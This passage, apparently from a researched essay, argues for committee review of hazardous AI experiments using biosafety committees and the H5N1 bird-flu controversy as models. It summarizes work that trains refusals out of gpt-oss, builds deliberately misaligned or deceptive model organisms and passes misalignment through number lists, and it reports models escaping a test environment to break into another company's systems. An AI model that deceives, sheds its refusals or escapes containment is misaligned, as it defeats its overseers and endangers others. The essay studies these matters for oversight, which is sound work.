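# Prior Review of Hazardous AI Research by Oversight Committees

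## Hazardous AI experiments and the biology committees proposed as a model

Prior review of hazardous research means that people other than the researchers examine a planned experiment and decide whether it can start. Biologists have worked under such review for decades, but in artificial intelligence (AI), researchers and their employers mostly make the decision themselves. The proposal to change this applies to AI safety research in which researchers deliberately make a model more dangerous so that they can study the danger. For example, they may train it to deceive, or to get better at hacking or at biology relevant to weapons.

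A developer that never tests how much harm its model could do may find out when somebody misuses it. But to run the test, the developer has to draw out the dangerous ability first, which leaves it with a more dangerous model. The forum question *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* raises the same problem for warning systems. Biologists use "gain-of-function" for experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability, though in policy debates it usually means making a pathogen more dangerous. The question's author wants a toolkit that would detect an AI system assembling the parts it needs to become dangerously powerful, but sees no way to test the toolkit without building some of those parts, which looks very much like gain-of-function work.

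A committee might be able to decide case by case which hazardous AI experiments should go ahead, so that researchers need not choose between avoiding them all and running them without supervision. Whether it could depends partly on what the experiments involve, since some are far more hazardous than others, and partly on which of biology's committees serves as the model.

### Drawing out a dangerous ability

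A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly compares the model's output with the output the developer wants and adjusts the weights slightly, until the wanted output becomes likely. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of further training that starts from a finished model and uses chosen material. It costs little compared with the original training but can change a model's skills or behavior considerably. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model, fine-tune it again and pass it on. Nobody can recall the copies. If the developer publishes the file, the model is called an open-weight model.

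Dangerous-capability fine-tuning is further training that raises or reveals a model's skill at something harmful, so that researchers can measure the worst it could do. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The published version refuses harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, so OpenAI would have learned little about what a determined criminal could do with the model by testing only that version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore took the role of a criminal with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

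They first rewarded a copy of the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. Then they trained it for skill, using biology questions and a web browser in one run and practice hacking puzzles in another. They tested how well the model answered expert biology questions and found mistakes in laboratory procedures, and how many hacking exercises not included in its training it could solve. They compared its scores with those of other models and, in biology, with those of human experts.

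The biology scores rose substantially, though partly because the model had stopped refusing. The hacking scores barely changed. Overall, the fine-tuned model stayed below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its threshold for high risk. This finding contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned weights, and the paper describes the method only in outline.

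This kind of result is a lower bound on the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated it, because they had limited training data and simple tools and were testing a model from mid-2025. They also thank outside groups for feedback, including the evaluation group METR and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Such feedback is useful, but it is much weaker oversight than having outsiders decide whether the training should begin.

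### Building a misaligned model

In misaligned-model construction, researchers train a model to deceive, cheat or pursue bad goals so that they can study the failure. They often call the resulting model a model organism, after the animals used in medical research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such models to mice that medical researchers give a disease so that they can test treatments before trying them on people.

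In one well-documented example, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security vulnerability (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*). As they expected, the model wrote insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AIs should enslave humans. They named this unexpected effect emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's, and with the newer GPT-4.1 the share rose to about half. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, such as for teaching. The researchers hypothesize that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content.

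GPT-4o was hard to study closely because OpenAI does not publish its weights. The best open-weight version was also poorly suited to study, since it gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones a third of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues set out to build a model that gave misaligned answers more often and incoherent ones less often.

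1. They used GPT-4o to write three sets of training examples, in which innocent questions receive harmful answers from a single narrow field: bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or reckless advice about extreme sports.
2. They fine-tuned open-weight models on these sets.
3. They put eight open-ended questions to each resulting model and had GPT-4o score every answer for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, so that gibberish did not inflate the figure.

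The best of the new models gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the misaligned share ranged from 18% to 39%, depending on the training set. The effect appeared in all nine models that Turner and colleagues tried, from three model families, including one with 0.5 billion parameters, which an ordinary laptop can run. It tended to be weaker in small models; one with a billion parameters reached 9%. A very small change to a single layer of a mid-sized model was enough to cause misalignment. The team then released the code, training data and fine-tuned models for anyone to download.

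The breadth of this misalignment is disputed. One reader of the authors' summary objected that the new models are trained on bad advice and then asked questions that invite advice, which is a much shorter step than going from faulty code to praise of slavery. The authors replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that the user murder their husband is quite a long step. The objection affects how much the model organism can teach about misalignment in general, and therefore the benefit a review would weigh, but not how cheaply the organism can be made.

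Other readers worried about the data. The team had posted its files of harmful answers as plain text, which web crawlers might collect and add to the training data of future models. The team thought harm was unlikely but agreed that the fix was easy, and moved the data into a protected archive. A reviewer could have asked for that before publication. But checking the training files would not have covered every way that harmful behaviour can spread to other models. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a model can pass on misalignment through lists of numbers. The researchers had a misaligned model write number sequences, removed those with negative associations such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. The harmless-looking output of a model organism may therefore need as much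 care as its weights.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, argues for deliberately building deceptive models to study. The failures they feared most, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal, had almost no empirical examples, and researchers were choosing countermeasures largely on philosophical grounds. Researchers who wait for a natural example may not recognize it, because a model that deceives well looks just like an honest one. It therefore makes sense to start with a model they have made deceptive themselves.

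They had two uses in mind for such models. Researchers could study how likely a failure is and what causes it, and test methods for detecting it or training it away. And if the danger turned out to be real, a convincing demonstration would help laboratories and governments agree on costly measures, such as a pause in building larger models, much as scientific consensus had supported the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. If deceptive models proved very hard to make, that would be evidence that the problem is easier than they had feared.

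A model organism is stronger evidence when its makers did less to induce the failure. If a model deceives after being explicitly trained to deceive, researchers learn only that deception is possible. If it comes to deceive under ordinary training, or under training designed to prevent deception, that is evidence about what will happen in practice. Hubinger and colleagues proposed starting with heavy prompting and gradually withdrawing it. They conceded that an artificially induced failure might arise by a different mechanism from a natural one, in which case a fix that works on the model organism might not work on other models. Betley's insecure-code model is fairly strong evidence by this standard, because its makers trained it only to write insecure code.

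They also addressed the objection that the research could itself produce a model that does serious harm. They argued that in 2023 the best models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that fine-tuning an existing model would add little to its abilities. As long as nobody released the organisms publicly, the remaining risk was that a model might manipulate its makers or escape its data centre. For this reason they wanted the work done early, on the weakest models that could show the failure, and they recommended revisiting the concerns after some progress.

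Those circumstances have not all lasted. Turner and colleagues released their model organisms. This seems defensible for a tiny model that gives bad advice, and it let other groups study the same model, but the 2023 argument did not cover release. The leading models are also no longer weak. In July 2026, as Carter Musheno recounts in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another company's systems. That was an evaluation, not an attempt to build a misaligned model, but an argument that relies on models being unable to escape still needs to be checked again for each new model. The clearest reason to have someone else check is that the people who propose an experiment are probably the least worried about its risks.

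Musheno, writing for a Washington think tank, also distinguishes between dangerous models and misaligned ones, a distinction any such checker would need. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did what its users asked, but people worried about what a thief or a careless colleague might do with its weights. The half-billion-parameter model organism is badly misaligned but can do very little. A reviewer would have most reason to worry about an experiment that combined danger and misalignment by training a highly capable model to work against the people running it.

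### The two biological committees

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) is a local body that must approve certain biological experiments before they start. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, requires one at the institutions it supports. Current rules centre on recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, meaning genetic material that people have recombined or made. At the University of Alaska Fairbanks (UAF), for example, researchers need prior approval for all work with recombinant DNA, according to UAF's *IBC Information*, and a university official appoints the committee's members. A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace the current rules with ones that cover biohazards generally, including unaltered disease-causing microbes. It defines an IBC as a committee that reviews, approves and oversees projects, and would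 require each to have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. The policy would also cover privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money. NIH took comments on the draft until October 2026 and has not yet put it into force.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a federal advisory committee. Its charter, on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, provides for "technical advice, guidance, or recommendations" to government departments on the oversight of biomedical research. The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members, whose fields range from virology to law enforcement and scientific publishing. The board is a small operation, expected under its charter to hold about three meetings a year and to need some $147,000 in running costs before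 staff support, plus a fifth of one person's working time. NIH lists no meeting after November 2024, and the charter, filed in April 2024, was to expire after two years unless the government renewed it. The board's most recent listed task, which touches on AI, is to find ways to identify and reduce the risk that computer models and datasets help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) approve individual experiments, while the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) only gives advice. They are easily confused because both deal with dangerous biology and both are proposed as models for AI research. A virologist who wants to alter a virus's genes needs her local IBC's consent but has no reason to apply to the NSABB, which may at most have influenced the rules the IBC follows. An AI board modeled on the NSABB could recommend good rules and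 still leave the decision about each experiment to the laboratory that wants to run it. An AI committee modeled on an IBC could stop an experiment, but it would sit inside the institution whose work it judges, and that institution would choose its members.

Several publications have proposed extending such review to AI. Jordan's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) draws on the biosafety, human-subject and animal committees. Kenneth Bernard, the former White House official who wrote the NSABB's founding charter, made his proposal in Newsweek's *Lenient Rules for Bio Research Put the World at Risk* (2023). *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) would apply the framework for dual-use research of concern to language models. That framework covers legitimate life-science work whose results someone could directly misuse to cause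 serious harm. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a survey of AI in chemistry, also proposes extending such review to AI, while *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) limits its proposal to biological research that uses AI.

The proposals differ in the powers they would grant. Bernard asked for a national expert committee that would review AI programs and give guidance, much as the NSABB does. The chemistry review suggests an international organisation that could make approval compulsory for high-risk AI research. Joe Borelli, in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), also draws the comparison with biology, but instead of a committee he calls for compulsory reporting of AI incidents, which would begin only after something had gone wrong.

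## How local biosafety committees approve experiments, and how well they do it

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) rule on individual experiments, so their record is the closest available evidence on how a review committee inside an AI laboratory would work. They have existed for fifty years, and virtually every US research university has one, but researchers and journalists have learned very little about whether they make research safer. They have learned a fair amount about whether the committees meet, keep records and have enough staff.

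### From registration to approval

Suppose a university biologist wants to put a new gene into lung cancer cells using a lentiviral vector, a disabled virus that laboratories usually make from HIV. She fills in a registration that describes the gene, the virus, the cells, the laboratory and the people who will do the work. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI* explains that, under the NIH guidelines, she also makes the first risk assessment and proposes the containment herself.

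Her assessment starts from the organism's risk group. Risk Group 1 contains organisms that do not make healthy adults ill, and Risk Group 4 contains those that cause severe or fatal disease that usually has no treatment. Laboratories have a matching scale of biosafety levels (BSL), from an ordinary bench at BSL-1 to a sealed facility at BSL-4. The two numbers often match, but committees commonly allow disabled vectors made from HIV, a Risk Group 3 virus, at BSL-2 because the vectors cannot reproduce. Other genetic changes can make an organism more dangerous than its risk group suggests. NIH has asked for comments on whether risk groups are still a useful baseline for modified organisms.

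Next, a biosafety officer, a safety specialist on the university's staff, screens the registration. *Overcoming regulatory gaps in biological materials oversight by enhancing IBC protocol review* (Rainer and Cook, 2016) describes this step at North Carolina State University, where the officer makes recommendations to the committee and often acts as go-between. The chair then finds reviewers. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired Virginia Tech's committee, described the job in Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). Protocols were 50 to 100 pages long, and if nobody on campus knew the pathogen, he sent the protocol to someone at another institution. The reviewers check whether the containment suits the organism, whether the staff have the right training and equipment, and what they will do about a spill.

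Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) mostly decide whether a particular laboratory can do an experiment safely. They do not judge whether the experiment is worth doing. The committee at North Carolina State, for example, considers only containment and safety. An AI committee that had to decide whether anyone should build a particular dangerous model would face a harder question, and the IBC record provides little evidence of how well a local committee would answer it.

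The full committee then meets. Environmental Health & Engineering's *Mock IBC Meeting Packet* (2023), a practice exercise, gives an invented company's committee one hour for a training session on lentiviral vectors, a new lung cancer protocol and its other business. Real meetings vary in length. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *December 2025 IBC minutes* (2025) record a half-hour teleconference with 11 of 21 voting members present, while the University of Washington's *Meeting Minutes* (2021) cover a session scheduled for two hours. At New York Medical College, an Undark reporter heard members debate whether a study belonged at BSL-1 or BSL-2. At Columbia University, a community member questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study both SARS and MERS coronaviruses had adequate procedures to keep them from mingling. The members can approve a protocol, approve it subject to changes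 such as a higher containment level, or refuse it.

Once the committee approves, the biologist can start. She must report accidents to the committee and return to it with any significant change to the project. NIH sees little of this, since it receives the committee's membership list every year but decides only a few restricted classes of experiment itself. Under the current rules, the institution must also report significant accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within thirty days (NIH, 2026). It must tell NIH immediately if somebody is clearly exposed to an organism at BSL-2, or possibly exposed at BSL-3 or BSL-4. It also needs NIH's consent before it lowers the containment level of any project.

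### Self-government since Asilomar

This system came from scientists' own worries. In 1974 a panel under the biochemist Paul Berg warned in *Science* that some recombinant DNA might prove hazardous, for instance if bacteria engineered to resist antibiotics escaped. The next year Berg chaired a meeting at the Asilomar conference center in California, where the attendees, mostly senior scientists, drew up a plan for managing the risk. NIH turned the plan into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines are conditions of funding and do not have the force of law. If an institution breaks them, NIH can demand changes and, in theory, withdraw its money.

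Some people objected to this arrangement from the start. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed giving oversight to an independent commission, and major scientific organizations campaigned to defeat the bill. At a 1976 hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, councilmember David Clem complained that the same agency would fund, encourage and police the research. Cambridge passed its own biosafety regulations, but few other cities did.

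NIH later relaxed the rules. By 1987, the experiments that still needed a committee's prior approval made up only about a sixth of what the 1976 guidelines had covered, according to *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Supporters of AI review could take some encouragement from this, because it shows that cautious initial rules need not be permanent.

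### Committees that did not answer, or did not exist

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, asked 390 IBCs for their minutes. NIH requires committees to keep minutes and give them to anyone who asks. Hammond was looking for information about bioweapons and had not set out to test the committees. Many universities refused, and others struggled to produce any record of a committee. Hammond recalls that Utah State, a hub of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

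The Sunshine Project rated the committees on their replies. The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* reported that fewer than 5% of 439 committees met the project's own standard for adequate public oversight. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005) covered Hammond's ratings of 218 university committees and the response from NIH and the committees, who said the guidelines had been misunderstood. NIH had already sent committees a memo about public access, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (2004), and at the end of that year it reminded every institution it funded that biosafety review was important.

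Hammond's ratings show how the committees treated a stranger's request, which is a poor measure of how carefully they review experiments, since a committee may be reluctant to share its minutes and still do good work. A committee that never met, however, cannot have reviewed anything, and later surveys suggest that Utah State was not an isolated case. Undark recounts that researchers surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Among those that answered, many were failing to train their members and many let some research proceed without review by the full committee, both of which broke NIH's rules. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to ensure that the relevant experiments reached the committee.

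Undark repeated Hammond's test on a small scale in the autumn of 2021. Its reporter asked eight institutions in the New York City area for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent minutes and an invitation, and a fifth had its minutes ready after almost five months. NYU Langone Health held its meeting entirely online but required the reporter to come to a conference room in Manhattan and watch it there with three staff members present.

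The three meetings the reporter saw were better than one might expect given this reluctance, with brisk discussion of the kind described above. But three is a tiny sample, and the committees that let a journalist in were probably among the more confident ones.

NIH cannot easily tell which committees are typical, because it does not audit them. Jessica Tucker, a senior NIH official, told Undark that auditing is not really a funder's role and that NIH works with institutions on problems as they arise. Institutions can check themselves using the questions in NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) self-assessment tool* (2014). NIH does sometimes step in, as it did in 2007, when it decided that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly and made the members review all the relevant research on campus again.

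### Workload, missed experiments and staff

GAO has the most detailed count of committee decisions, though it is almost forty years old. In 1987 it surveyed the chairs of all 312 registered IBCs, and 261 replied. Among the public-sector chairs, 93% said their committee rarely or never refused a proposal, and 81% said it approved more than half of them without changes. The workload was light. Just over half had reviewed five proposals or fewer in the previous year, and 63% said the full committee had met no more than twice in two years to discuss recombinant DNA. Adelman's description of the job suggests that a busy committee now has much more to read.

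Of the committee chairs in the public sector, 35% thought it at least somewhat likely that research needing their approval was going on without their knowledge. GAO checked this against an earlier study of 25 universities where researchers were considering releasing engineered organisms outdoors. At most of these universities, the committee's chair had reviewed no such proposal and did not expect one.

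In June 1987, for example, while GAO was at work, the plant scientist Gary Strobel injected 14 elm trees on Montana State University's campus with an altered bacterium meant to fight Dutch elm disease. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told him that the experiment needed its approval first. The university's committee had asked every department about such projects, but Strobel had not replied, and he wrote to the committee only after starting. He first called his actions civil disobedience against a review that would have upset the testing schedule, then apologized. The committee later concluded that the NIH guidelines probably did not apply, since the bacterium seemed to contain no recombinant DNA, although EPA's rules did. The university's president reprimanded Strobel, and EPA sent him a letter that made new applications harder. The committee's chair thought these penalties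 too mild and feared that researchers would now decide for themselves which experiments needed review.

More recent surveys are mainly about resources. In *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, 57% of institutions had at least one full-time employee to support the IBC, compared with 86% for the animal research committee and 85% for the human subjects committee. Gillum and Vogel (2022) explain part of the shortage. Researchers cannot charge biosafety staff to their federal grants, so the institution has to pay for them, and the jobs often have low salaries and high turnover. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper based on surveys, interviews and workshops, calls US implementation fragmented, uneven and highly dependent on what each institution can afford.

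Staffing also seems to affect how widely institutions look for dual-use research. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, sent a survey to 1,096 biosafety contacts and received 541 full or partial responses, 520 from the United States. Federal policy at the time required dual-use review only for a short list of pathogens and experiments. Among respondents at institutions with a single biosafety specialist, 20% said their institution also reviewed experiments outside the list, compared with 56% at institutions with five or more. About one in eight of those who answered did not know whether their workplace did any research covered by the policy. On average, respondents rated the policy's effectiveness at reducing risk at 2.80 out of 5.

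These are opinions from people inside the system, and about half of those contacted did not respond. The survey also did not test whether committees can recognize a dangerous experiment. Researchers could test this by sending many committees the same set of invented protocols, some with a hidden dual-use problem, which would also show how far the committees agree. Nobody appears to have done this. There is little information on turnaround time beyond a commercial target. Advarra, a company that runs IBCs for paying clients, aims to review proposals within six business days.

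None of these studies measured how many accidents the committees prevented, and apparently no other published study has. GAO called the safety record of recombinant DNA research exemplary but warned against crediting the committees for it. Many scientists thought the technique posed little risk, and much of the work was exempt from review. The good record therefore doesn't show whether the committees prevented many accidents or had hardly any to prevent.

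### The case that biosafety professionals make

People who run IBCs reasonably answer some of this criticism by saying that counts of meetings and refusals miss much of what a committee does. Rainer and Cook describe an inspection at North Carolina State in which the animal research committee asked for a list of the venomous snakes on campus. The list included cottonmouths and several kinds of cobra, which researchers were milking for venom. The university referred the problem to the IBC, which brought in a reptile specialist from the state zoo and a reptile curator from the state science museum. The committee examined how staff handled the snakes, how secure the building was and whether local hospitals could treat a bite. It then recommended returning some of the snakes to their owners because there was no antivenin for them. The researcher and the university agreed at once.

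The NIH guidelines did not require that review, and the committee did not have to refuse anything. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs* reports that most respondents said their IBC reviewed biological hazards beyond what NIH required. Rainer and Cook argue that this extra review fills gaps, since a standing group of experts can look at a new kind of hazard years before anyone writes a rule for it. Such early review may be the most attractive feature of the IBC model for AI, where the hazards change faster than the rules.

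GAO's figures also fit the claim that committees work largely through advice. Over two years, 84% of the public-sector committees used consultations between a member and a researcher to encourage compliance, while 5% suspended an approval. About three quarters at least sometimes approved a protocol with changes. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that researchers fix their plans before the vote, or that the committee approves everything, which is roughly what researchers at Virginia Tech were used to before NIH intervened, according to Adelman. Judging a committee therefore requires seeing the protocols before and after review.

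Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, adds that institutions have their own reason to avoid weak committees, because an accident would cause them serious trouble, and that weak programs are rare in her experience. The surveys from 2002 to 2010 make her account hard to accept in full. The incentive is surely real, but it depends on the institution thinking an accident is likely enough to justify spending money on prevention.

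### What the 2026 draft would repair

NIH published its draft biosafety policy in August 2026, after listening sessions around the country. Most of the main changes match complaints that critics or practitioners had already made.

| Current guidelines | Draft policy | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cover recombinant and synthetic genetic material | Cover biohazards generally, including toxins and unaltered pathogens | Hazardous work needs no review if nobody has altered any genes |
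| Full committee reviews every protocol that needs approval | One member or a subgroup may approve listed low-risk classes | Routine work takes up scarce time, and some committees already took forbidden shortcuts |
| Institution registers its committee and updates NIH every year | Institution gives a written assurance, which NIH must approve, every four years, and posts the current roster online | Some committees existed only on paper |
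| Public can request incident reports under freedom-of-information law | Institution posts all incident reports online, including minor ones | Outsiders wait months for records |
| Institutions choose their own format for incident reports | Institutions must use NIH's templates for incident reports and minutes | Records are hard to compare |

The biologist with the lentiviral vector would probably still need approval from the full committee. The draft allows quick approval for some disabled viral vectors, but not for those that, like lentiviral vectors, insert themselves into the cell's DNA. Committees would no longer have to ask NIH before lowering containment for Risk Group 2 organisms. In return, institutions would have to report every compliance violation at any biosafety level to NIH, including any failure to obtain a committee's approval.

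If NIH adopts the draft, the public records would make another survey like Hammond's much easier, and might finally let researchers compare committees' decisions with the incidents that followed. But NIH's list of the main changes includes no routine audits, and the committees would remain inside the institutions they oversee. Comments on the draft closed in October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the earliest it could apply is April 2027.

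### What an AI laboratory's committee would inherit

Like an IBC, a committee inside an AI laboratory would have local knowledge as its main advantage. Its members would know who can copy the weights, how well the test machines are cut off from the internet, and which team tends to skip steps when a deadline is near. An outside board would have to ask about all of this and might not know what to ask. The internal committee's members could also settle many problems by talking, without a formal vote.

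The committee would also depend on the institution it judges. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, has served on the Rutgers University IBC for twenty years and thinks it works well. But he sees a built-in conflict of interest in the national system, because institutions review their own research. Adelman was seeking tenure while chairing Virginia Tech's committee, and had to tell senior colleagues that their work fell short. An employee on an AI company's committee would have no prospect of tenure, and might have to hold up an experiment that her managers wanted finished before a product launch.

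Hiring an outside committee only partly solves this. By 2022 three companies together ran more than 1,000 institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), and one charged around $6,000 a year. Critics worry that a company known for refusing protocols would lose clients. Advarra, which runs IBCs for clients, replies that its pay does not depend on the decision and that a reputation for rubber-stamping would ruin it.

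Boston goes further and requires all BSL-3 and BSL-4 research to have approval from a second committee as well as the institution's own. The city's public health commission convenes this committee, and the laboratory neither appoints nor pays it. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, says the requirement slows research and does not necessarily make anyone safer. The commission answers that its inspections give residents an assurance that federal oversight alone cannot. Neither side can prove its point without a measure of accidents prevented, but the city's committee at least does not answer to the university that wants the work done.

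## How national review of dangerous biology has worked

Local biosafety committees mostly check whether a laboratory can contain an experiment. The US government has added national review for the few experiments whose results could help somebody start a pandemic. It has rebuilt this system several times, and the versions have failed in different ways. In 2011, national reviewers first saw two alarming experiments when the papers were ready to print. Under the system that began in 2017, hardly any projects reached the reviewers. In 2025, the government stopped about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, a disease that had barely featured in the debate. The remedies for these failures partly conflict, because broader review covers more of the dangerous work but also more of the harmless work.

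### Two teams make bird flu spread through the air

The H5N1 strain of bird flu began devastating bird populations in 1997. It also infected some people, and in the early 2000s it killed more than 60% of them, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University and two colleagues recount in *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* (2021). The virus rarely spread between people, and health officials wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily. In 2006 NIH convened a panel of experts, who recommended experiments to find out. NIH then funded several projects, including those led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo.

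Both teams used ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Fouchier's team took an H5N1 virus from Indonesia and gave it mutations that made it better at infecting human cells. They then let it evolve in ferrets until it could travel through the air in a cough or a sneeze. Kawaoka's team mutated a single H5N1 gene and inserted it into a milder flu virus. With four mutations, this hybrid also spread through the air between ferrets.

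Several bodies reviewed Fouchier's H5N1 research before it began. He needed a Dutch government permit to work with the airborne virus, and received it in 2007. The ministry and its independent scientific advisers on genetic modification concluded that the risk would be negligible under the proposed conditions, according to the team's own account in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012). NIH also sent the proposal to outside reviewers, who liked it. CIDRAP's *Fouchier study reveals changes enabling airborne spread of H5N1* reported that Dutch and American inspectors approved the laboratory before and during the research.

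In Wisconsin, the university's biosafety committee and a separate Biosecurity Task Force reviewed Kawaoka's project. Mellon (2012), in a talk to university research administrators, listed these reviews ahead of the NIH funding and said they covered dual use as well as biosafety. Kawaoka has said that H5N1 was already a "select agent", one of the dangerous microbes and toxins whose handling the US government regulates.

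Apart from the Wisconsin reviewers, these people seem to have concentrated on whether the virus could escape. Robert Webster, a virologist on NIH's 2006 panel, said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* (2012) that the panel paid close attention to biosafety but dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". Paul Keim, then acting chair of the NSABB, the federal advisory board, thought they should have come up. In 2004 an expert panel under the geneticist Gerald Fink had listed seven types of experiment that deserved close scrutiny. The bird-flu work matched at least two of them, since it changed which animals the virus could infect and made the virus spread more easily.

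### The board's advice and its reversal

Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. On October 12, eight members of the NSABB began receiving the two manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the board soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks, the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

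On November 21 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but to leave out the methods and data, which only approved scientists and health officials would receive. It had never recommended such a restriction before. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first disliked withholding information, but he changed his mind when he saw how easily somebody else could repeat the experiments.

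The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees NIH, accepted the advice in December. But nobody had a working system for sharing the redacted details with only some readers. NIH's director, Francis Collins, later told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set one up quickly. Redaction also caused a diplomatic problem, because countries such as Indonesia had recently agreed to share flu samples with the rest of the world, and officials there thought it sounded like a way of keeping the results from them.

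In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a closed meeting, attended mostly by academic flu researchers, who recommended publishing both papers in full. At the meeting, Fouchier and Kawaoka also explained that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which had not been clear to everyone. NIH then asked the NSABB to review the papers again.

The board met on March 29 and 30, 2012, and its members had two hours to read the revised manuscripts in silence. They voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. On Fouchier's paper they voted 12 to 6 for publication after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side:

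- The majority now thought that neither paper described a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for them in wild birds, and that withholding the data could damage international cooperation on flu.
- The minority thought that Fouchier's virus appeared to be as pathogenic as the natural strain and that his paper would directly help somebody misuse it. They doubted that the benefits would arrive soon, since existing surveillance was too slow to spot a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and viruses in the wild might evolve along a different path.

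It is hard to tell how much of the reversal came from new evidence. Fouchier's team had clarified the paper without changing its methods or results. By the time of the vote, redaction was no longer realistic, so members who thought the details risky had to choose between full publication and none. Keim said that even some members who voted for publication were uneasy. David Relman, who voted against, said he had too little time to assess new data that had not been peer reviewed. Michael Osterholm, another member, complained in a leaked letter that the organizers had chosen one-sided presentations to favor publication. NIH's Amy Patterson disputed this.

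The board also had an awkward relationship with NIH. The agency supported and managed the board, had paid for the flu research, and funded several board members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favored publication of both papers, admitted it had crossed his mind that voting against publication could hurt him, but said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute involved, called the idea of revenge preposterous.

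Science published the Fouchier team's paper that June, as Herfst, Schrauwen and colleagues (2012), in *Airborne Transmission of Influenza A/H5N1 Virus Between Ferrets*.

### Would earlier review have changed anything?

In its March 2012 findings, the NSABB blamed the timing of the review and repeated that institutions should identify dual-use problems early in a project, and certainly before a manuscript is ready. It had recommended this in 2007, but scientists resisted the extra procedures and the government did little. On the first day of the March meeting, the government published a policy requiring federal agencies to look for dual-use research among the projects they funded.

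A national board that first sees an experiment as a finished paper is too late to stop the researchers from making the virus, and can only debate who should be allowed to read the methods. An AI committee that first reviewed hazardous experiments at publication would be just as late, because the dangerous weights would already exist and someone might already have copied them.

But the bird-flu case does not show that earlier review would have stopped the experiments. Reviewers in two countries approved them in advance, and at least one group had considered dual use. In February 2013, NIH introduced a rule requiring scientists to set out the benefits and risks of such H5N1 studies before receiving funding (Los Angeles Times, *Studies of H5N1 bird flu to require strict reviews*). An official explaining the rule told WFSU (2013) that both controversial studies would have passed it, though with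 much more discussion at the start.

Earlier review might still have been worthwhile, and its main benefit would probably have been safer versions of the same experiments. The board found Kawaoka's paper easier to approve because he had put the altered gene into a milder virus. A reviewer in 2007 could have asked Fouchier whether a similarly weakened virus would answer the scientific question. A reviewer could also have required a plan for handling sensitive results, which would have given NIH years to work out the export-control problem that prevented redaction in 2012.

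### The funding pause

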